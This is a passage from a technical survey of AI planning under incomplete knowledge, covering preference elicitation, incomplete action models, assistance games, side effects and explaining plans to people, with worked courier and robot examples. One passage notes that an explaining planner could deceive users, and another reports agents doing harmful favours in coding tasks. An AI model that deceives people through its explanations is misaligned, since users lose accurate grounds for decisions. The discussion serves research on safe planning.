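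The planner should choose its next question based on the next decision. Suppose the next parcel can go by a fast plan (six hours, £10) or a slow one (ten hours, £6). The fast plan is better if the customer values an hour at more than £1. After an error-free choice of p7, the planner could ask whether she would pay 50p to save an hour. This splits the remaining weights in half but can't improve the decision, because the slow plan is better if she says no and the two plans have the same expected score if she says yes. Asking whether she would pay £1 splits the weights three to one, but it improves the expected score from 7.33 to 7.17 (lower is better).

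### What a question costs

In *Preference-Guided Planning*, Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018) built a hierarchical planner that asks an expert for advice while it plans. At each step, the planner scores each option for breaking a task into smaller ones as 1/*L* + 1/*D* + *A*, where *L* is the length of the plan after a short simulated continuation, *D* is the number of goals still unmet, and *A* is the number of the expert's preferences for that option minus the number against it. It then gives each option a probability proportional to e^score. When the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is above 0.5, the planner asks the expert for advice.

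The planner accounts for the burden of asking a question only through that threshold. Suppose one option leads to four actions and two unmet goals, and another to eight actions and four unmet goals. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.375, which gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41 and an entropy of 0.68 (using natural logarithms). The planner therefore asks, although the first option looks twice as good by both measures. If the expert prefers the first option and rejects the second, the entropy falls to 0.29 and the planner continues. The planner would also ask about two equally good options, even though the answer could not improve the plan.

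The planner can still save the expert's time, because one answer may cover many later decisions. In a block-stacking problem, the expert can say that the robot should put a block on the table, rather than on another block, whenever there is space.

Das and colleagues tested the planner in 12 domains with a ten-minute limit. It solved more problems than planners that received all their advice in advance, asked for advice at random or had none, and its plans were shorter on average. The advice it asked for changed its decision in 86.88 per cent of the cases where the advice applied, compared with 77.17 per cent for advice given in advance. But the researchers acted as the experts themselves. Their "preferences" are advice about how to search, and they judged the plans by length, so the results support asking for advice at the right moment but don't concern a customer's tastes.

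*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) treats questions as sensing actions with their own costs, which may include annoyance. The planner compares those costs with the value the answers would add to the plan. In the paper's tour guide example, a visit to the pub is worth 40 if the tourist likes social activities and 20 if not.

Suppose there is time for one stop, the tourist is equally likely to be either type, and a museum would be worth 30 to anyone. Without asking, the guide can expect 30 from either stop. If it asks, it can take sociable tourists to the pub and the others to the museum, for an average of 35. The question is therefore worth asking if asking it reduces the tour's value by less than 5. If the museum were worth 45, the answer wouldn't change the plan, so the question would be worth nothing.

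An exact search through all the possible answers was feasible only on small problems, so Lindsay and colleagues adapted a faster planner that treats the answer to a question as something it can choose. Unmodified, this planner never needs to ask, because it can plan a visit to the pub and assume afterwards that the tourist was sociable. They corrected this by scoring each stop when the tour reaches it, using the average or the lowest value if the guide still doesn't know the tourist's taste.

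The corrected planner has a reason to ask first, but it still assumes the answer will be favourable. In the example, it compares 40 after a favourable answer with 30 without asking, so it values the question at 10, although the question is worth only 5. The same kind of optimism led the rescue robot to search too many rooms.

With simulated users, the planner reduced total costs by between 6.56 and 9.93 per cent in four domains, compared with a planner that never asked questions and used average values. In three of these domains, Lindsay and colleagues also tried allowing questions only at relevant moments, such as asking about museums while in one. This reduced costs by less, between 6.69 and 7.96 per cent, because the guide had sometimes already committed to other stops by the time it asked.

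### Assistance games

The simulated tourist answers questions but has no strategy of her own. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both act to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. Since the person knows this, she may choose an action partly to teach the machine.

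Suppose the customer chooses among p1, p3 and p7 for her first parcel, and the machine then chooses between the fast and slow plans for the second. Her weight is 0.65, so she values an hour at about £1.86.

| Her choice for parcel 1 | Score | Machine's choice for parcel 2 | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p7 | 9.55 | slow | 8.60 | 18.15 |
| p3 | 9.80 | fast | 7.40 | 17.20 |

For the first parcel alone, p7 is slightly better, but if she picks it, the machine estimates her weight at 0.33 and sends the second parcel by the slow plan. If she accepts a slightly worse plan for the first parcel, she gets a much better one for the second.

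If the machine takes her choice of p3 at face value, it will infer that her weight is above 0.667. In an assistance game, it allows that she may be teaching it. Customers with weights above 14/23, or about 0.61, do better by picking p3, so the machine should infer a weight between 0.61 and 0.77 from p3 and one below 0.61 from p7. These revised estimates don't change which plan it would use for the second parcel after each choice, so neither she nor the machine has a reason to change behaviour.

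The machine also has a reason to let the customer decide. In the earlier example where her weight was equally likely to be 0 or 1, letting her choose raised the average score by 4 points, so waiting for her is worth up to that much. But if the machine is certain that her weight is 0, it calculates no benefit from waiting, even if that weight is wrong. An assistance game therefore protects the customer only if the machine's initial distribution includes her real preferences and its model of how she chooses is reasonable.

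### Learning from plans that worked

A planner with an incomplete action model may also have a library of plans that people have already carried out successfully. *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* (Zhuo, Kambhampati and Nguyen, 2012) uses such a library to repair new plans. Its system, ML-CBP, works in four steps.

1. It makes a rough plan from the incomplete model, consisting of pairs of actions in which the first provides something the second needs.
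2. It matches the objects in each old plan to those in the new problem, so that the initial states and goals have as many facts in common as possible.
3. It cuts the matched plans into fragments and keeps those that occur often enough.
4. It joins fragments that overlap until they cover the rough plan, and removes unusable actions from the ends.

In their example, a robot has to stack block B on A, C on B and D on C, but C starts on top of A. The rough plan includes lifting C off A and later stacking it on B, but not what to do with C in the meantime. The old plans supply the missing step, putting C down on the table.

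Zhuo and colleagues tested ML-CBP on 100 new problems in each of three domains. With 40 per cent of the model's predicates missing, and keeping only fragments that occurred at least 15 times, it solved 88 per cent of the problems in Blocks, 84 per cent in DriverLog and 79 per cent in Depots. Lowering this minimum to five reduced the figures to 80, 78 and 73 per cent, because ML-CBP then kept worse fragments. Raising it to 25 excluded some good fragments, and ML-CBP solved fewer problems in two of the domains.

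ML-CBP generally did better than OAKPlan, an existing planner that reuses old plans. But OAKPlan is designed for a complete model, and Zhuo and colleagues gave it the incomplete one. In Blocks, ML-CBP's successful plans were about a third longer than those an ordinary planner made with the complete model (46.8 actions against 35.2).

RIM, which the same three researchers described in 2013, uses successful plans to refine the action model before planning starts. Any planner can then use the refined model, but a mistake in it can affect every later plan. ML-CBP goes back to the library for each new problem, so it takes longer to plan but doesn't have to turn everything in the library into preconditions and effects. Zhuo and colleagues suggest a combination in which the library would gradually supply annotations for possible preconditions and effects. A robust planner could then use these annotations.

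Successful plans are weak evidence for a missing precondition. Suppose a gripper has only ever lifted light balls. However many successes there are, they can't confirm that a ball must be light, because a gripper that can lift anything could have produced the same records. One success with a heavy ball would rule the precondition out.

### Learning from a detour

A demonstration can provide stronger evidence if the robot knows the teacher doesn't waste effort. *Domain Concretization from Examples* uses this to detect features that are missing from the model altogether, so nobody could have annotated them.

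In one of its examples, a teacher packs three items. She puts the first in a box, stacks the second on top of it, and opens another box for the third. Her plan takes eight actions, but according to the robot's model, stacking all three in one box would take seven. The robot assumes that the teacher's plan is as short as possible, so it concludes that something must have ruled out the shorter one. The second item was fragile, but the robot's model does not include fragility.

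The program then searches for ways to add a new feature to the model. In each candidate model, the demonstrated plan must work and no shorter plan may exist. The program keeps the candidates that add the fewest features and require the fewest changes. The planner uses the translation described earlier to look for one plan that works in as many of these models as possible.

The researchers made 14 incomplete versions of two standard domains by removing one to three features. The resulting plans succeeded in every test, while an ordinary planner using the incomplete model failed in every one. The researchers provided enough demonstrations for every test to succeed, so the perfect score was guaranteed. The number of demonstrations needed, between two and six, is more informative.

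The search took much longer when more features were missing. With one missing feature, the two faster search methods took at most about three minutes. With three features missing from the Rovers domain, only one method finished in time, and it took about seven hours. That method considers demonstrations one at a time and can discard the correct model early.

The researchers also removed only features that were false at the start of each problem. A packing robot would face a harder task, because it could know that some hidden feature matters without knowing which of today's items are fragile. The method handles this by treating every combination as equally likely. A sensor or a label on the item would be more useful.

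### Learning from failures

A failed action can confirm a precondition that successful plans can't. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, learns this way while carrying out plans made by DeFault, and uses what it learns when it replans. They reported that Goalie failed and replanned less often than an agent that ignored the gaps in its model.

A robot learns less from a failed action when more than one possible precondition was unmet. Suppose picking up a ball has two possible preconditions, that the ball is light and that the gripper is dry, and each is real with independent probability 1/2. The robot tries to lift a heavy ball with a wet gripper and fails. At least one precondition must be real, so the probability of each rises to 2/3. The robot can then try a light ball with the gripper still wet. If this succeeds, the gripper doesn't have to be dry, so the first attempt must have failed because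 the ball has to be light. If it fails, the gripper has to be dry, and the probability that the ball has to be light returns to 1/2.

This reasoning assumes that the rules don't change. If the gripper once lifted a heavy ball, the robot will permanently rule out the precondition that a ball must be light, even if the gripper later wears out. In *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models*, Bryce, Benton and Boldt (2016) make this objection to earlier work by Weber and colleagues on refining incomplete models.

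Their alternative, Marshal, helps people keep an action model up to date. They describe an incident in planning work on the International Space Station. One task used nitrogen from a tank, while another had to close the tank's valves to check it for leaks. The flight controllers knew that the two tasks couldn't overlap, but the planners' software didn't include this rule. Several plans happened to keep the tasks apart, but eventually one let them overlap and failed.

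Marshal keeps between 128 and 1,024 candidate models and changes some of them at each step, in case the rules have changed. It weights each model by 0.99 if the model agrees with the latest observation and by 0.01 if it doesn't. Suppose the models with the nitrogen rule have a total probability of 1 per cent before the failure. Ignoring any changes to the models, their combined weight afterwards is 0.01 × 0.99 and that of the others is 0.99 × 0.01, so the two groups are now equally likely. Marshal can then ask someone about the rule. It gives priority to questions whose answers would best show whether the latest plan works.

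Bryce and colleagues tested Marshal in four domains with a simulated user whose model changed six times. After each change, Marshal received 108 plans and could ask up to three questions per plan. Asking more questions reduced its errors or at least did not increase them. The most accurate version applied each change to every action of the same type and used rules of thumb about realistic changes, for example that an action often deletes its own preconditions.

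Versions that allowed for change generally did better than one that assumed a fixed model. However, the fixed version also ignored the plans and learned only from direct edits and answers, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of expecting change from the benefit of learning from plans.

### How one gap hides another

The methods so far each explain what they observe by a single gap, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. If the courier's customer had only £10 to spend, p7 was the only one of the three plans she could afford, so the planner can learn nothing from her choice about how she values time.

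Kambhampati gives the example of a traveller who takes the bus six times, the train five times and the plane three times. She may have had no choice on many of these trips, so the bus is not necessarily her favourite. His group's method corrects for this by changing the counts to one for the bus, four for the train and twelve for the plane.

The following history, invented for illustration, would explain the reversal.

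| Options available | Trips | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| bus | 6 | bus |
| bus and train | 5 | train |
| bus, train and plane | 3 | plane |

She took the plane whenever she could, so the six bus trips are not evidence of her preferences. If all three options had been available every time, the same counts would indicate that the bus was her favourite. The correction therefore needs a record of which options were available for each trip, as well as the one she chose.

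*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (2010) describes this method in more detail. The method represents a user's preferences as probabilities for the different ways of breaking down a task, and treats the more probable ways as preferred. Uncorrected counts of observed plans are enough to predict what a user will do as long as her options stay the same. To predict what she would do if her options changed, for example if an airport opened nearby, the method uses an automated planner to work out the alternatives she had on each trip and reweights the observed plans.

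This makes the learned preferences depend on the action model. Suppose flying required a visa that the traveller didn't have, and the modeller left out this precondition. The planner would treat flying as an option she rejected on every trip and wrongly conclude that she dislikes it. Observing more trips would make it more confident in that conclusion.

The error can also go the other way. The packing teacher's extra box has at least three possible explanations.

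| Explanation | Missing information |
|---|---|
| The second item is fragile. | a precondition of stacking |
| She likes tidy boxes. | a preference |
| She is saving space for an item that isn't on the robot's list. | an object |

*Domain Concretization from Examples* considers only the first explanation, a missing physical rule, because it assumes that the teacher is minimising the number of actions. If she opened a second box just because she likes tidy boxes, the robot will infer a physical rule that doesn't exist and follow it even for customers who would rather pay for one box. Further demonstrations by the same teacher might not reveal the error, but a demonstration by a less tidy colleague would, as would asking the teacher why she opened the second box.

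### Recognising a goal with an incomplete model

Sometimes the observer doesn't know which goal a person is pursuing or exactly what her actions do. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* addresses this with *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. In the gripper example, "holding the ball" is a landmark for getting the ball to room B. The more of a goal's landmarks the observer has seen, the more likely that goal is.

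An incomplete model makes some landmarks uncertain. The thesis uses *definite* landmarks, which depend on known effects, *possible* landmarks, which depend on possible effects, and *overlooked* landmarks, which the program misses at first but finds while watching the agent. In one example, the observer has seen three of the first goal's four landmarks and two of the second goal's three. The goals score 0.75 and 0.67, so the program chooses the first. A second version gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share, which raises the first goal's score to 0.80.

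The tests covered 15 domains in which 20 to 80 per cent of the preconditions and effects were uncertain. The next table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the version that counts all landmarks equally. The baseline ignored the uncertain parts of the model.

| Uncertain share of the model | Baseline | All three kinds of landmark | Without possible landmarks | Overlooked landmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
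| 20% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The overlooked landmarks alone gave most of the improvement. The possible landmarks added almost nothing, but the modeller's annotations still helped because the program also uses possible effects to check for overlooked landmarks. The program took less than three seconds in most domains and didn't have to make a plan for every candidate model.

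The program had the important advantage that the correct goal was always on its list of candidates. If a traveller were heading for a town that wasn't on the list, the program would still return the listed town that matched best. As the models became less complete, the average number of goals it returned rose from 1.34 to 1.98. When it returns two goals, asking the person may be better than choosing one at random.

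### Asking about a wish or about a fact

An agent built on a language model can often ask its user a question in plain English, but it still has to work out what kind of information it lacks. Suppose a customer tells the agent to get a parcel to Leeds by Friday "without spending too much". The agent finds a £5 service that should deliver on Friday and an £8 service that delivers on Thursday. It may not know whether she would pay £3 more to have the parcel arrive a day earlier, or whether the £5 service runs this Friday, which is a public holiday.

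Only the customer can settle a doubt about her wishes. If the doubt is about the timetable, the agent should check the timetable, since she would probably have to guess. A measure of uncertainty such as entropy doesn't distinguish between these doubts. If the agent drafts ten plans, and five use one service and five use the other, the entropy is the same whether the plans differ because the agent is unsure of her wishes or because it is unsure of the timetable.

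The agent could separate the two by adding the timetable to its instructions and drafting the plans again. If the new drafts match, the doubt was about a fact. If they still differ, it should ask the customer. Checking the timetable first can also make the question unnecessary, because if the £5 service isn't running on Friday, only the £8 service meets her deadline.

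## Cases that fit more than one class, or none

### A robot scratches the floor

Accidental damage can be hard to classify. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy box across a room, as its owner asked, and scratches the wooden floor. If its action model doesn't list "floor scratched" as an effect of pushing, this is a case of model incompleteness. If the model does list that effect, but nobody has told the planner that the owner minds scratches, it is a case of preference incompleteness.

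*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls such damage a *negative side effect*, an unwanted effect of an action in addition to its intended ones. The paper gives three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect in advance: side effects are hard to foresee, the agent may work in a different setting from the one where its designers tested it, and human preferences are hard to learn or write down. Only the last is a preference gap, but the title uses "incomplete knowledge" for all three. The paper also classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. None of these properties distinguishes effects the agent failed to predict from effects it didn't know were unwanted.

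The distinction matters because it affects the remedy.

| Does the model predict the scratch? | Does the planner know that the owner minds? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | a test push, or checking the floor while pushing |
| yes | no | asking the owner |
| no | no | a complaint from the owner, or a mat on the floor |

In the last row, the robot can't ask for permission to scratch the floor, because its model doesn't predict a scratch. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method for this case, the robot learns a penalty from the user's feedback. It then keeps the penalty as low as possible while keeping its performance on the task within a set amount of the best it could achieve. If the quickest plan takes 10 minutes and the limit is two extra minutes, the robot will take an 11-minute route that avoids the wooden floor, but not a 15-minute one.

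This method makes up for a gap in the action model by changing the objective, and the robot may never observe the scratch itself. The changed objective can fail when circumstances change. If the owner fits felt pads to the box, a robot that has learned only the penalty may keep taking the detour, even though a robot that has learned what causes scratches can go straight across.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests both kinds of repair on language-model agents that do favours for one another in coding tasks. A penalty for harming an absent team reduced the harmful share of the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also made the agents do fewer favours. Feedback about which code had broken later tests reduced the harmful share to 20.7 per cent and made the agents do more favours.

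Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, treat side effects as a problem of incomplete preferences. Their robot knows all the effects of its actions but not which ones the user minds. It has to reach a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes. The robot avoids all these changes until it has permission, and it can ask about only a few of them.

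The robot chooses its question by minimax regret, which means picking the question with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose it can reach the switch in 4 minutes over the carpet, 8 through the door, or 12 by a route that changes nothing. If it asks about the door and the user would have allowed only the carpet, it takes the 12-minute route and loses 8 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and the user would have allowed only the door, it loses 4. It therefore asks about the carpet.

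Zhang and colleagues say that their robot has a complete model, but *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) cites their work as dealing with an "incomplete model". Either label can seem right. A box may contain something fragile, and the user knows what is inside, but the robot knows neither the contents, which are a fact about the world, nor whether she is willing to risk them, which is a preference. If she says "don't move that box", she settles both, so the label makes no practical difference. The label would matter if she didn't know what was in the box either, because the robot would then have to look inside.

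In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts with no route it knows is permitted. It asks one question at a time until it finds a permitted route or establishes that none exists. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet, and each also requires moving a different box. The user would allow the carpet with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, while asking about the boxes first takes 2.24, because a refusal about the carpet rules out both routes. The method assumes that the robot's description of the world already includes the carpet and the boxes. The robot cannot ask about anything the description leaves out, such as scratches.

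Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's example of a robot on a pavement doesn't fit any of the three classes. The robot has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. The designer knows this but leaves sliding out of the planner's model because planning with fewer outcomes is faster. If the robot slides, it has to stop and plan again in the street. Since nobody lacks information, the remedy is to choose when to use the extra computing time that the full model needs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's planner uses the full model in states that are likely to lead to danger and considers only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

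### A user who cannot rank two plans

In Kambhampati's preference gap, the planner lacks information about how the user ranks the plans. But the user may not have a complete ranking. Suppose the courier's customer has all the information she wants about p7 (12 hours, £5) and p1 (4 hours, £25), but still can't say that either is better or that they are equally good. The planner could not then learn a ranking of the two by asking her questions.

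This is different from being indifferent. If the two plans were equally good to her, taking 50p off the price of p7 would make p7 better. So if she still can't choose after the discount, she wasn't indifferent.

The standard theory of expected utility assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann dropped this assumption but kept others such as transitivity, which means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He showed that, under some technical conditions, a utility function still exists that gives a higher number to the preferred option and equal numbers to options between which the person is indifferent. But a single function can't fully describe the person's preferences, because it may also give one option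 a higher number than another when the person can't compare them.

A set of functions can. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved, again under technical conditions, that such a person's preferences correspond to a set *U* of utility functions. She considers A at least as good as B exactly when

E[*u*(A)] ≥ E[*u*(B)] for every *u* in *U*,

where E is the expected value. If the functions disagree about which option is better, she can't rank the two.

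For the courier's customer, each trade-off weight gives one function. Suppose her set contains every weight from 0.6 to 0.75. As before, lower scores are better.

| Plan | Score at *w* = 0.6 | Score at *w* = 0.75 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p7 | 9.20 | 10.25 | 9.73 |
| p3 | 10.20 | 9.00 | 9.60 |
| p1 | 12.40 | 9.25 | 10.83 |

She prefers p3 to p1 because p3 scores better at every weight in the range. She can't rank p7 against either of them, because p7 scores better than both at a weight of 0.6 and worse than both at 0.75.

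Nguyen and colleagues' formal definitions allow for such a user. Two plans can be incomparable, and an optimal plan is one that the user considers at least as good as every other, so this customer has no optimal plan. But ICP assumes that she has a single exact weight.

The average puts p3 slightly ahead of p7, but she doesn't prefer p3. If the courier takes 50p off p7, its average falls to 9.56 and the order reverses. She still can't rank them, because p3 remains better at 0.75.

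Averaging also treats her choice as evidence of a definite weight. If she picks p7 by tossing a coin, the planner will infer that her weight is below 0.667 and may use that estimate for her next parcel. By the ICP formula, letting her choose between p3 and p7 improves the expected score by 0.22, but this assumes that she has an exact weight and picks the plan that suits it.

Averaging keeps a planner's choices consistent. Suppose a planner will swap its current plan for any other that the customer doesn't rank below it. It starts with p7 at £4.50, swaps this for p3, and then swaps p3 for p7 at £5. The customer now has the plan she started with but pays 50p more. A planner that ranks all plans by their averages can't make this mistake. However, a planner can also avoid it without a complete ranking, by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already given up.

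A small set of plans is still a sensible answer for such a customer. The planner can offer p3 and p7, the pair ICP would select for this range of weights, and leave out p1. But it shouldn't use her choice to narrow the range, and if it has to choose for her, either plan is acceptable. In practice, it may be hard to tell a customer who has no ranking from one who hasn't worked hers out yet.

### A request that rests on a false belief

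Suppose a customer asks the courier to take the long road because she thinks the bridge is closed, but it reopened yesterday. Her request looks like a preference for the long road. A planner that treats it as one will follow a slower route that she wouldn't want if she knew the bridge was open.

In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati deal with this kind of mismatch by giving the planner a *mental model*, an estimate of what the person believes about the robot and its task. In their search-and-rescue example, a commander outside the building has a map from before the disaster. Some paths are now blocked and others have opened up, so the robot's best route may look like a mistake to her.

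The robot can follow a plan close to what she expects, provided the plan also works in the robot's own model. Or it can follow its best plan and explain the relevant differences between the models, which Chakraborti and colleagues call *model reconciliation*. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model that must make the robot's plan the best one in her model too.

In the courier example, the bridge route really takes 25 minutes because of a queue, and the long road takes 30 because of roadworks. The customer doesn't know about either delay.

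| What the courier tells her | Bridge route in her model | Long road in her model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | closed | 20 minutes |
| the bridge is open | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| the bridge is open, but there is a queue | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| the bridge is open, and there are roadworks on the long road | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| all three facts | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |

The shortest explanation that works is that the bridge is open. But if the customer later hears about the queue, she will think the long road is faster again. Telling her everything about the recommended route, as in the third row, has the same problem. Mentioning the bridge and the roadworks is enough to make the explanation *monotonic*, which means no other difference between the models can overturn its conclusion.

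The planner can also weigh the length of the explanation against the cost of simply doing what she expects. Chakraborti and colleagues minimise

|E| + α · (extra cost of the plan),

where |E| is the number of corrections and α is how much the planner cares about extra cost. Taking the bridge requires one correction, for a total of 1. Taking the long road requires none but adds five minutes, for a total of 5α. The courier should therefore explain if α is above 0.2.

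A user's beliefs could fit into the existing three classes, because they are facts about her that the planner may lack, like her trade-off weights. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) puts a person's knowledge, capabilities and preferences into one human model. But a fourth class might still be useful, because a planner that mistakes a belief for a preference can respond in the wrong way. Suppose a user asks for the long road because she thinks the bridge is closed. A planner that treats her request as a preference may offer her several versions of the long road, when she only needs to know that the bridge is open.

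A user's false beliefs seem to justify a separate class when the planner has to interpret her requests or explain its plans. The planner can correct a false belief, which may change what she asks for, whereas its questions don't normally change her trade-off weight or the true action model. If she asks for the long road and seems to think the bridge is closed, the courier can tell her that it has reopened and ask whether she still wants that route. If she does, perhaps because she dislikes bridges, her request was a preference.

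Correcting people's beliefs also brings a risk of manipulation. Chakraborti and colleagues require explanations to agree with the planner's own model, and note that without this rule the planner could deceive people. They cite a study in which participants were generally positive about lying for the greater good, especially if the teammate wouldn't find out.

"The user's beliefs" may be too broad a class. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) uses six models and separates what a person believes about the task from what she believes about the AI system. Thinking that the bridge is closed is a mistake about the task, while thinking that the courier's van is too heavy for it is a mistake about the courier. Tulli and colleagues add the person's ability to reason from her beliefs and the vocabulary she uses to think about the task.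 A customer who knows every travel time may still add them up incorrectly. She then needs to see the calculation, because more facts about the roads wouldn't help.

### Errors that nobody marked

An unmarked error in an action model is clearly a case of model incompleteness, but the group's method for handling incomplete models doesn't cover it. Even a plan with a robustness of 1 may fail if the true model is outside the completion set.

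Suppose the modeller marks "ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball, with a weight of 1/2. The ball is heavy, so carrying it to the next room has a robustness of 0.5. Pushing it along the floor has no annotations, so that plan has a robustness of 1. But the doorway has a raised sill, and nobody thought to make "no sill" a precondition of pushing. Pushing the ball therefore fails every time despite its robustness of 1, while carrying it may work.

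More careful modelling can't remove this problem entirely. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention two long-standing obstacles: nobody can list everything an action requires (the *qualification problem*) or all its indirect effects (the *ramification problem*). A change of setting can also expose an omission. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the system was deployed in Asia.

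Marking the known gaps still helps. Let *q* be the probability that the true model lies outside the completion set. If a plan has robustness R, its real chance of success is between

(1 − *q*) · R and (1 − *q*) · R + *q*.

The lower figure assumes that the plan fails in every model outside the set, and the upper figure assumes that it always succeeds there. If *q* is 0.1, raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.81–0.91. This is an improvement even though the planner can't identify the unmarked errors.

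The planner can still choose the wrong plan if one plan is more exposed to unmarked errors than another. Suppose each general action description has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing an unmarked error that would ruin any plan using it. A plan that uses eight descriptions and has a robustness of 1 then succeeds with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66. A plan that uses three descriptions and has a robustness of 0.8 succeeds with probability 0.95³ × 0.8, or 0.69. The second plan is slightly more likely to succeed, although its robustness is lower. Precautions that add new kinds of action can therefore reduce a plan's chance of success if all those actions have to work.

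If a plan with a robustness of 1 fails, and the planner was right about the initial state, the true model must lie outside the completion set. In the sill example, under both candidate models, pushing should have worked. After the failure, each has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule can't update them any further. A planner that had reserved some probability for "none of these models" could instead conclude that its description of pushing was wrong and ask a person to check it. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly suggest that if an explanation doesn't satisfy the user when it should, the robot can infer that its model of her is wrong and look for more information.

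### Is the division only a matter of notation?

A modeller can often rewrite one gap as another, which may make the classes seem less real. The translation described earlier turns an uncertain precondition or effect into an unknown fact about the initial state. An unknown person can become a placeholder whose existence is an unknown initial fact. A preference can become a hidden fact, such as "the owner minds scratches", that determines whether an action incurs a penalty.

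A modeller can also write preferences into the action model. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which a certain condition must never hold during a plan. A modeller could enforce this with extra preconditions that block any action leading to the condition. Zhang and colleagues note that a rule against changing a feature can go into the transition function, which describes what actions do, or into the reward function. If the owner forbids scratches, the planner can remove the actions that cause them or penalize those actions heavily, and it may produce the same plan either way.

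The three classes partly reflect the modeller's notation, because the modeller chooses where a gap appears in the planner's input. That choice can have practical consequences. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* reports that turning conditions to avoid into preconditions adds a large overhead and often doesn't work well. The original form is also easier for people to write.

But rewriting a gap doesn't change who can settle the question, or when. Suppose a planner has two hidden initial facts, "the gripper can lift heavy balls" and "the owner minds scratches". They look the same in the input, but a test lift reveals only the first, while the robot can learn the second by talking to the owner. To choose a good plan, the planner also needs a description of which actions or questions reveal each hidden fact. Once the modeller adds this, the two gaps look different in the input again.

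The modeller can't faithfully rewrite every gap as a hidden fact. To turn unknown people into initial facts, she has to limit how many there can be, and if the robot may keep discovering rooms, no finite list of placeholders covers every case. She can't make the sill in the doorway a hidden fact until somebody thinks of it. If the customer can't rank two plans, a hidden fact about which one she prefers would give the planner a nonexistent preference to look for.
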